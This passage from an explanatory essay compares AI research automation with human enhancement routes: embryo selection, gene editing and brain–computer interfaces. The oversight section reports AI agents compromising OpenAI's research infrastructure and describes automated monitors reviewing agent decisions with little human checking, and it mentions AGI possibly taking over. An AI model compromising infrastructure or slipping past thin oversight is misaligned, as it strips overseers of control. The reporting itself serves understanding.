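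Davidson's inference that AI had already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Google's result, unless the companies differ greatly or measure progress differently. Outsiders can't easily find out which. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

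### What programmers get done

Independent researchers have measured the effect of AI on ordinary programming, where they can count finished work. In METR's trial from early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

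That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved greatly. METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, estimated that returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new participants 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, since many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

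*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality held up. But the target gave developers a reason to split the same work into more changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, 2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times, the formula puts coding at about 36% of the work of producing a release. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range, but it shows how a very large gain in one activity can lead to a much smaller gain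 in finished products without anyone working badly. The flat downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since more software does not create more people who want it.

### Pushing people out of the loop

If people are the bottleneck in AI research, their employers have a reason to stop relying on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can also lose their role without anyone deciding to remove them, because supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires.

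Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, actions and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the person eventually approves requests without paying close attention. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests, while they get less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar effect, which she called the irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could make later models worse.

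Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of work or from programmers' own accounts, so it doesn't show how quickly AI researchers lose these abilities. Mitchell and colleagues don't think the decline is inevitable. They recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice to preserve skills. All of these take human time, which is what limits the speed of the research.

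Anthropic's agents already do too much for people to supervise them closely. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Machines therefore do nearly all of the monitoring, though people may have designed it and chosen its priorities.

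As AI improves, competition makes it more attractive to remove people from research. Suppose AI's own work takes almost no time, and a company drops a human check that used to take 1% of the original schedule. If human work took up half of that schedule, dropping the check makes research about 2% faster. If human work took up only 2%, dropping the check doubles the speed. A company that keeps the check could then fall behind one that drops it, even if both would prefer to keep it. The Next Web reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one company would simply change who leads.

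Companies sometimes give up speed for control. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. When it tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra fell by 59% in the following week. Other models received about 85% of the computing power Astra lost, so most of the research moved to them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Rules that applied to every company would reduce the advantage a company gains by checking less than its rivals.

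The usual reply is that people will keep the most important part of the work. OpenAI says its researchers still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning also made up very little of what its agents wrote, but this small share is weaker evidence than it seems. A plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so an agent could greatly influence a project's direction in a few sentences.

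The reply also combines decisions about what AI should be for with decisions about which experiments to run. People can keep authority over the first kind however capable machines become, because that authority depends on law and ownership. Knowing which experiment is likely to work is a skill that machines can learn. In the benchmark experiments, people helped most by supplying that kind of skill, and a one-sentence goal added little. The newest models that METR tested were already getting better at designing evaluations. If people fell behind machines in this skill, they could still have the final say, but their choices would no longer improve the research.

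## Embryo selection and genome editing

Unlike chess programs, diagnostic chatbots and research agents, genetic methods would change the mind itself, as Hsu's argument about designers requires. The mildest of these methods, embryo selection, is already on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and some companies now help parents choose the one with the highest predicted IQ.

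### How a polygenic score is made

Some conditions depend on a single gene. Sickle cell anaemia, for example, results from a specific mutation in the HBB gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so testing any one of them is almost useless. A polygenic score adds their effects together.

To build a score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of millions of places in the genome, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, and the researchers estimate how much the average test result changes with each extra copy. Anyone's score is then

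score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant and b is its estimated effect. Because the estimates are noisy, software shrinks most of them towards zero. It also divides the credit among neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together. The researchers then try the score on people whose data they did not use. The share of the variation in test results that it explains is called R².

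A variant can predict test results without having any effect on the brain. It may be more common in a region with good schools. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, so a variant that makes parents read more could raise their children's results even if the children do not inherit it. People also tend to have children with partners of similar education, so variants with good effects turn up together and each appears to have a larger effect than it does. Predictive power from these sources does not help anyone choose between two embryos from the same parents, which would grow up in the same home.

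Comparing siblings removes most of these effects. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* explains that genetic differences between siblings come almost entirely from chance, since each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA. Its twin study found that differences between families contribute significantly to what the scores predict about education and cognitive ability. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that researchers have not found the same pattern for body measurements, personality or health.

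Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that the latest polygenic score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

### The gain from choosing the best of several embryos

If parents have n embryos and choose the one with the highest score, its expected advantage over an average embryo is

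expected gain = E[best of n] × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points

E[best of n] is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is halved because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents. R² must also reflect the score's effect within families. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

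The best scores available in 2026 explain about twice as much. Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a 13-question reasoning test was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families. Because the test is so short, luck affects the results. After correcting for this and combining the data with a smaller American sample, Herasight found a within-family correlation of 0.45, which gives an R² of 0.20 and a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos.

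The correction is reasonable because parents want a more able child, and noise in the test hides part of the effect on ability. Without the correction, the gain would be just under 6 points. But the correction treats whatever stays the same when people retake the test as general intelligence, though some of it may be skill at that type of question. Herasight also kept parts of its method secret, so other researchers cannot reproduce the score to check its accuracy.

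The formula gives these gains for other numbers of embryos and other scores:

| Number of embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 26.6 |

The last column shows roughly how much a perfect score could add. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* puts the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.6 in adult twins, but the part due to common variants at only 0.20. The 0.20 figure comes largely from short tests, and the true value may be above 0.35. Scores based on common variants could therefore improve somewhat, but even a perfect score would add less than 13 points with ten embryos.

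Published estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they assume polygenic scores of different accuracy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), expected a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5. Ehud Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), used the scores available at the time and found an average gain of about 2.5 points. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

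Parents will often gain less than the table indicates because the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. If each of ten embryos had a 50% chance of leading to a birth and the parents tried them in order of score, the gain would fall from 7.3 IQ points to about 5.3. Most of the difference in IQ between siblings also remains unpredictable. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, a child chosen for a 7.3-point advantage would still have a lower IQ than a sibling with an average score about 30% of the time.

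### What the companies sell

Several American companies offer polygenic screening, including Orchid Health, Herasight, Nucleus Genomics and Genomic Prediction, which Hsu co-founded. According to an NPR report carried by WAER (2026), Orchid Health predicts only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Herasight charges up to $50,000, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight claimed at launch a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points. The formula gives roughly the same gain for 7 to 17 embryos with Herasight's score.

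In September 2026, Nucleus claimed an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos. Parents who did not use the test would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the gain from choosing is about 7.2 points. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank and reported that it explained about 19% of cognitive variation within families. This is close to Herasight's result, but both companies tested their own products on UK Biobank data.

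Also in September, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* still listed intelligence among the traits Nucleus offered to predict.

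The ruling and the 7-point estimate can both be right, because selecting embryos by a score can raise the average IQ of many children even if the score often fails to pick the most able embryo in a particular family. No company has yet confirmed even the average gain by following children chosen for IQ until they were old enough to take a reliable test. Merchant also points to a 2021 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found no statistically significant difference in expected education between embryos selected for it and embryos picked at random. Newer scores for cognitive ability are stronger, but that result is a good reason for researchers who do not sell the scores to test them.

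The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build them. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. At 59%, a gain of 7.3 points would fall to 4.3.

A small gain in average IQ has a larger effect at the top of the range. If the average rose from 100 to 107.3 and the spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 170. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote Hsu on the appeal of a test that would triple a child's chance of getting into MIT, and a shift like this could have that effect. But if only 1% of parents chose embryos this way, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 3%. Such selection would not make anyone superhuman, and the most able people would still come mainly from the other 99% of births.

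### Lab-made eggs and sperm

The number of embryos severely limits the gain from selection, which only about doubles when the number rises from ten to a thousand. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight therefore prioritizes in vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. A couple could then have hundreds of embryos.

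Larger gains might come from repeating the selection without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. Each round would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as many as 65 IQ points, and ten rounds as many as 130. The gains could accumulate because each round combines good genetic variants from different embryos, raising the average for the next round.

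Another proposal is to select individual chromosomes. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and passes on one of them or a mixture of the two. Choosing a whole embryo means accepting its worse chromosomes along with its better ones. If scientists could instead pick the better version of every chromosome from both parents, without any mixing, a polygenic score with an R² of 0.20 would give a gain of about 25 IQ points in one generation, compared with 7 for choosing the best of ten embryos.

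Benson-Tilsen, who advocates this research, lists the main problems still unsolved in 2026. Researchers have bred mice from lab-made eggs, but no one has a complete and efficient method for humans. Cells also accumulate damage as they grow in a dish. Nobody has shown how to select chromosomes in practice. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and if these marks are wrong, even a cell with the right DNA might not develop into a healthy baby. Cloned animals with incorrect marks often have serious defects. Methods that work in cells would therefore need long safety testing before anyone could responsibly use them to make a child.

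### Editing embryos and adult brains

Editing could introduce beneficial variants that neither parent carries. But if 10,000 variants of equal strength and frequency accounted for half of the variation in IQ, each extra beneficial copy would add only 0.15 points, so gaining 15 points would take 100 successful edits. Current editing tools can damage DNA near the intended site or change it elsewhere, and the risk grows with every edit.

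Scientists would also have to know which changes to make. A variant in a polygenic score may have no effect itself but sit close to another variant that does. This hardly matters for selection, because embryos usually inherit the two together, but editing only the variant that has no effect would not raise IQ. Some of the 100 edits would therefore fail to raise it even if the editing worked perfectly.

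Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults can consent. But a treatment would have to reach billions of cells, and it would miss many of them. Some genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is forming, so changing them later might have little effect. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but no experiment has shown any gain in a person.

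Benson-Tilsen concedes that a faster way to amplify adults' intelligence would be better, and says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop one. Without such an effort, he doubts that adult amplification would arrive before the germline methods. Natural variation shows how different genomes affect people who have had them since conception, but not how changing genes would affect an adult. Researchers would have to learn that by experiment, though they could see results much sooner than with embryos.

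### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu's 2015 essay in Nautilus estimated that improving every relevant variant at once would raise intelligence by "very roughly" 100 standard deviations. A simple model shows where such a number comes from. Suppose N variants affect IQ, each has a good and a bad version that are equally common, all have the same strength, and their effects simply add up. If they account for a share h² of the variation in IQ, then replacing every bad copy in an average person with a good one gives

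gain = √(2N × h²) standard deviations

With N = 10,000 and h² = 0.5, the gain is exactly 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points.

The number is so large because real people vary over only a small part of the possible range. In this model, everyone has 20,000 copies, and 10,000 of an average person's copies are good. Someone five standard deviations above the genetic average has only about 10,350 good copies. Hsu's estimate assumes that the last good copy adds as much as the first, even though nobody has ever had close to 20,000.

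The evidence that variants' effects simply add up comes from a much smaller range. The relationship between scores and traits is roughly linear up to about two standard deviations from the average, and the most able of eight billion people would be expected to lie about six above it. Hsu's estimate therefore extends the line about 50 times as far as researchers have checked it. Height also depends on thousands of variants with small effects, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so the same reasoning would predict people more than 8 metres tall. Bones and hearts would fail long before people reached that height. Brains also have limits, such as the energy they use and the size of skull that a mother can give birth to.

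Selective breeding can push a trait far beyond its original range. During a century of selection in Illinois, the oil content of one line of maize rose from about 5% to about 20%. But the plants in each generation had to survive and reproduce for the line to continue, which protected against genetic combinations that do not work. A scientist who made all the genetic changes at once would lose that protection.

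Many variants also affect several traits. Herasight checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorder, and no significant increase in autistic symptoms. This is reassuring about choosing among ten embryos, but much less reassuring about extreme changes. If each standard deviation of score worsened some other trait by 0.05 standard deviations, choosing the best of ten embryos would worsen that trait by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to notice. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would worsen it by half a standard deviation, and a larger change could cause harms that do not occur in the normal range.

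Hsu also expected algorithms for predicting traits to improve suddenly once they had data from about a million genomes, which he thought would take about a decade. By 2026, the largest genetic analyses of cognitive ability had identified 608 common variants and covered over 430,000 people, still short of a million, so his forecast remains untested for this trait.

His argument about designers requires only people clearly more able than any genius in history, and a gain of six or seven standard deviations, rather than 100, might be enough to produce them. But even that is beyond what advocates now regard as a sensible aim. Benson-Tilsen aims to let parents have children with an average expected IQ of about 175, and he doubts that anyone could safely reach 220. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 3.5 million is above 175, or some 2,300 people in the world. If the usual spread held around the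 new average, 10,000 such children would include 5,000 above that level, which would more than triple the total. This would be an enormous change, but most of these people would be similar in ability to the ablest people already alive, so they would not count as superhuman under the definition used here.

### Laws and ethical objections

American doctors' groups oppose the commercial use of polygenic screening. The ethics committee of ASRM, the country's main society for reproductive medicine, said in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (December 2025) that nobody should use the test to select non-medical traits. ASRM recommends the test for disease only in supervised research. These are professional guidelines, so companies can still legally sell the test. Many other countries are stricter. Britain prohibits screening embryos for polygenic conditions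 or for traits such as height, Al Majalla reports. No Australian company offers the tests, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*.

Editing faces more opposition. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Most countries with laws on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015, the US Congress began using annual budget laws to stop regulators from considering trials. Professional societies for gene and cell therapy have called for a ten-year moratorium. Benson-Tilsen points out that many of these rules concern editing, so they may not apply to selecting chromosomes or repeating selection in the lab. Governments could extend the rules once such methods existed.

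The ethical objections could also slow the spread of these methods. A future child cannot consent to an experiment. Parents make many other decisions for children without their consent, so this does not rule out every genetic choice. But it is a strong reason to move slowly when a mistake could affect someone for life and perhaps be passed on to their children. Each cautious test would take decades because researchers would have to wait to see how the first children turned out.

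Cost would limit how many people could use embryo selection or editing. Martschenko and Trejo compare the trend toward using these technologies with the film *Gattaca*, in which society divides into genetic haves and have-nots. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding could widen access, but voters would have to support a technology that many distrust. Polls in several countries have found more support for editing embryos to prevent serious disease than to raise intelligence.

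The psychologist Eric Turkheimer discusses Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight under the title *The New Eugenics Companies*. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilised people against their will in the name of improving heredity, often based on false science and racial prejudice. Benson-Tilsen answers that giving parents a free choice is the opposite of letting the state decide who should reproduce. The difference is important, but parents could still face social pressure, and a government could later use the same tools for its own purposes. The history also discourages scientists and funders from entering the field. A programme large enough to affect the race with AI would need scientists, funders and many thousands of willing parents.

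### Waiting for children to grow up

Even perfect technology would leave a long delay, because the children would still have to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 would be born in 2027 and might begin serious research between 2047 and 2052. Repeated selection on lab-made eggs and sperm might compress ten generations of selection into a few years, but it does not yet exist for humans. If it took ten years to develop, the first researchers it produced would start work between 2057 and 2062.

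Machine progress is much faster, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Even at a tenth of that pace, doubling every three years, the horizon would grow 256-fold in 24 years, from 27 hours to about three and a half years of full-time work. Nobody can know whether the trend will last that long. But amplification by this route can reach superhuman intelligence first only if machine progress slows much more than that, or stops short of superhuman intelligence for some other reason.

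Outpacing machine progress would also require more than one generation of very able people. If the first children were like today's best minds, they would still have to develop a safe way to raise intelligence further, and the next generation would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up. On that schedule, the first people with superhuman intelligence would appear around 2080 at the earliest. A few people in the first generation might be far above its average, but nobody could plan on it.

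Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. But he thinks nobody should be more than about 80% confident that AGI will arrive that soon. In his view, today's systems have acquired their skills mostly by copying what people had already worked out, still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and are worse at forming new concepts. Automated coding does not change his mind much, since he thinks coding never limited the most important research.

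He adds that the field is neglected. One more person might make little difference to AI safety, where 3,000 people already work, but a large difference as the third person speeding up intelligence amplification. He hopes that people with amplified intelligence could eventually help make AI safe, so he argues that even a modest chance of a long wait for AGI would justify the effort.

The weakness in this reply is that 15 years is too short a period to consider. A method that does not yet exist needs 30 years or more to produce adult researchers. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the chance that it will take at least 30 years falls quickly:

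| Chance of AGI within 15 years | Chance of no AGI within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 1% |

Benson-Tilsen's upper limit of 80% therefore implies only a 4% chance that the technology will matter in time. At 50%, the chance is 25%, and making the technology available a year earlier would raise it by about one percentage point. Whether that gain justifies a career or a large donation depends on the stakes and on what else the same work or money could achieve. Benson-Tilsen considers one percentage point a large gain because he thinks humanity's survival is at stake.

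Recent results have also weakened Benson-Tilsen's argument for long timelines. The new construction in the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is hard to describe as copying. Benson-Tilsen says he never doubted that current methods could prove theorems, and he can still point out that a proof is easy to check and that forming useful concepts in a new field may be much harder. METR's results on work requiring judgement partly support his argument, but models are improving at such work over months, and his argument requires the remaining gap to last for decades.

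A different objection is that very able people might speed up AI. Many of the ablest people already work on it, and parents cannot choose an embryo that will grow up to share their view of the risks. Benson-Tilsen suggests that amplification could reduce demand for AGI by offering another way to get the same scientific and medical benefits, though he doubts the effect would be large. Companies that expect those benefits from AI within a few years have little reason to wait for a generation not yet born.

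## Brain–computer interfaces

Surgeons can fit a brain–computer interface (BCI) in an adult, so this approach would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A BCI records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, and some versions also send signals back. Current trials mainly serve people who are paralysed or cannot speak, but Elon Musk, who founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016, expects humans and machines to become one, as Vance reports in *The Merge*. In 2018 Musk said the company's long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He saw the obstacle as a "bandwidth problem", because people communicate too slowly with their fingers.

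This proposal combines three improvements. Faster output would let people give computers instructions more quickly. Faster input would let them absorb information, or even whole skills, faster than by reading and practising. Added thinking capacity would let them remember more or reason better. Only added capacity would raise intelligence directly, while faster output and input would help only if slow communication is what limits people.

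Some advocates see brain–computer interfaces as the only way for people to stay in control of AI. *We have to Upgrade*, an online post that takes this view, estimates that upgrading people will take about 15 years, but that they will lose control of AI in about six.

### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and each electrode detects spikes from the neurons near it. Software counts the spikes many times a second, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into movements of a cursor. In a simple decoder,

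horizontal speed = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

where n is the number of spikes that an electrode has just recorded and w is a weight. A second sum gives the vertical speed. To set the weights, the participant tries to follow a moving target, and the software finds the values that best reproduce the target's known path. Newer decoders use a neural network instead of a sum.

Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a system in which each letter of an ordinary keyboard corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The participant tries to make the movement, a decoder predicts the letter, and a language model corrects unlikely strings of letters. Speech systems usually decode the separate sounds of attempted speech, which a language model then assembles into sentences. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End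 Speech Decoding* instead uses a single network to convert brain activity directly into sentences.

The recorded signals drift over time, so participants have had to recalibrate their decoders repeatedly. To address this, Neuralink trained an AI model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that much of this data was unlabelled and had long gone unused. The new decoder calibrates several times faster, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. An academic project, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Miller, Bouchard and colleagues, 2025), had already improved decoding on eight tasks by training on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. Advances in AI therefore also speed up the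 development of interfaces.

### Results for cursors and speech

A Neuralink participant using the new decoder controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* (2026). One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one target out of about 1,000 every second amounts to 10 bits per second. Able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so the participant was faster than a typical mouse user, but by less than half.

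Speech through a brain–computer interface is still slower than ordinary talking. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use. The system drew on a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of the words it produced wrong. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for this trial. It has not published a full paper or said what the test involved, so the result may not hold for everyday conversation.

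In the typing trial at Mass General Brigham, the faster of two participants reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. These are the speeds beside those of people using their hands and voices, converted at five characters to a word and one bit to a character:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | 6.3 |
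| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 |

Reliability may matter more to users than speed. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a speech implant independently for two years and could work full time. This is a great gain for someone who can no longer speak, but a healthy person would be undergoing brain surgery for an interface slower than talking and, at best, slightly faster than a mouse.

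### What companies have shown and what they have announced

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, and 26 by June, according to a social media post cited in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). The company has shown that participants can control computers and robotic limbs. It has only announced its next implant, with three times the capability, and a plan for more than 25,000 channels by 2028. The channel plan appears in McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a personal newsletter.

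Its rival Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had spoken in real time through the implant, choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits per second, but this is the device's information capacity, and nobody has communicated with it at close to that speed.

Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Merge Labs*. It hopes to detect neurons' activity with ultrasound, using proteins that strengthen the signal. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* calls this "early, early days", and the company has announced a research direction but no working interface. Synchron, which places its electrodes inside blood vessels, and the chipmaker Nvidia have also announced plans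 for an AI model trained on brain signals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*.

Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of up to 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. In October 2026 it published an atlas of the nervous system that combines recordings from 70 patients. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), Precision co-founder Benjamin Rapoport thinks that an interface to the whole brain depends more on collecting data than on building hardware to record a million neurons at once. Better data should improve the decoding of a person's intentions, but it would not make the person form them any faster.

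### Ten bits per second

The speed at which people form intentions may be the real limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. Someone typing 120 words per minute presses ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

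To check whether slow fingers explain the low figure, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one world record, the study phase took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the contestant took in 65 bits at just under 12 bits per second, with little need for fast movement. Memory champions absorb between 5 and 18 bits per second, depending on the event. Neuralink's cursor record is also close to these rates, although the implant bypasses the hand.

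Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he use a telephone. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

The exact rate depends on what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts its sounds, but about 13 if one counts words. Zheng and Meister's own list includes rates of up to 50 bits per second for recognising objects. But a more generous count raises the rate for ordinary speech as well as for an implant that decodes speech, so the implant gains no more room to improve on talking.

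Another criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Zimmer (2024) reports in *The New York Times* that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made this point about standing and walking, though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, puts a number on it. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* takes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and records them ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes

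14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This figure overestimates what the brain decides, because an arm's current position largely determines where it can be a tenth of a second later. Still, a person controlling a robotic body could use a much faster link than a person writing an email. But the argument that brain–computer interfaces would help people keep up with AI concerns research and planning, where finer control of movement would add little.

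Angle also points out that slow output can still require a sophisticated recording device. A speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate holds only a few characters. Companies therefore have a good reason to add electrodes even if Zheng and Meister are right.

Every measurement comes from behaviour, which is the most serious gap in the evidence because people might have a much faster stream of thoughts that never reaches their hands or voice. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but expects diminishing returns. A brain preparing to speak may activate several candidate words and suppress most of them. An implant that transmitted all of them would send more data without expressing more of what the person meant, because the person would still have to choose. The time needed to choose and confirm would then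 limit the speed of communication.

### A researcher with a tenfold faster output channel

Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day and writes 1,200 words, including notes, code and messages. At 120 words per minute, the typing takes ten minutes. The researcher spends the other seven hours and fifty minutes reading, thinking and deciding what to write. An interface ten times as fast would cut the typing to one minute, so the same work would take 471 minutes instead of 480, a gain of about 2%. For someone who types 40 words per minute, the gain would be about 6%.

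At the pace METR measured, machines would match a 2% gain in about three days and a 6% gain in about nine. Even an infinitely fast channel would save the fast typist only one more minute a day.

Larger gains come from giving the computer more of the work. Preparation filled 85% of Licklider's thinking time. If a computer had done it ten times as fast, his work would have gone more than four times as fast overall. But he could have asked for a graph in one typed sentence, so the gain would come almost entirely from the program that draws it, not from a faster link between him and the computer.

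### Faster input

The case for faster input looks stronger at first, because people learn slowly. At 10 bits per second, a person taking in information day and night for a century would absorb less than four gigabytes, which a computer can copy in seconds. An implant that could load a medical education into someone's memory would save years of study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt AI development, answer in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that screens already get information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing information as words. They argue that an implant that merely put the same data somewhere in the brain would be no improvement. To load knowledge, it would have to connect new facts correctly to the person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing the "data format"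 that brains use for them.

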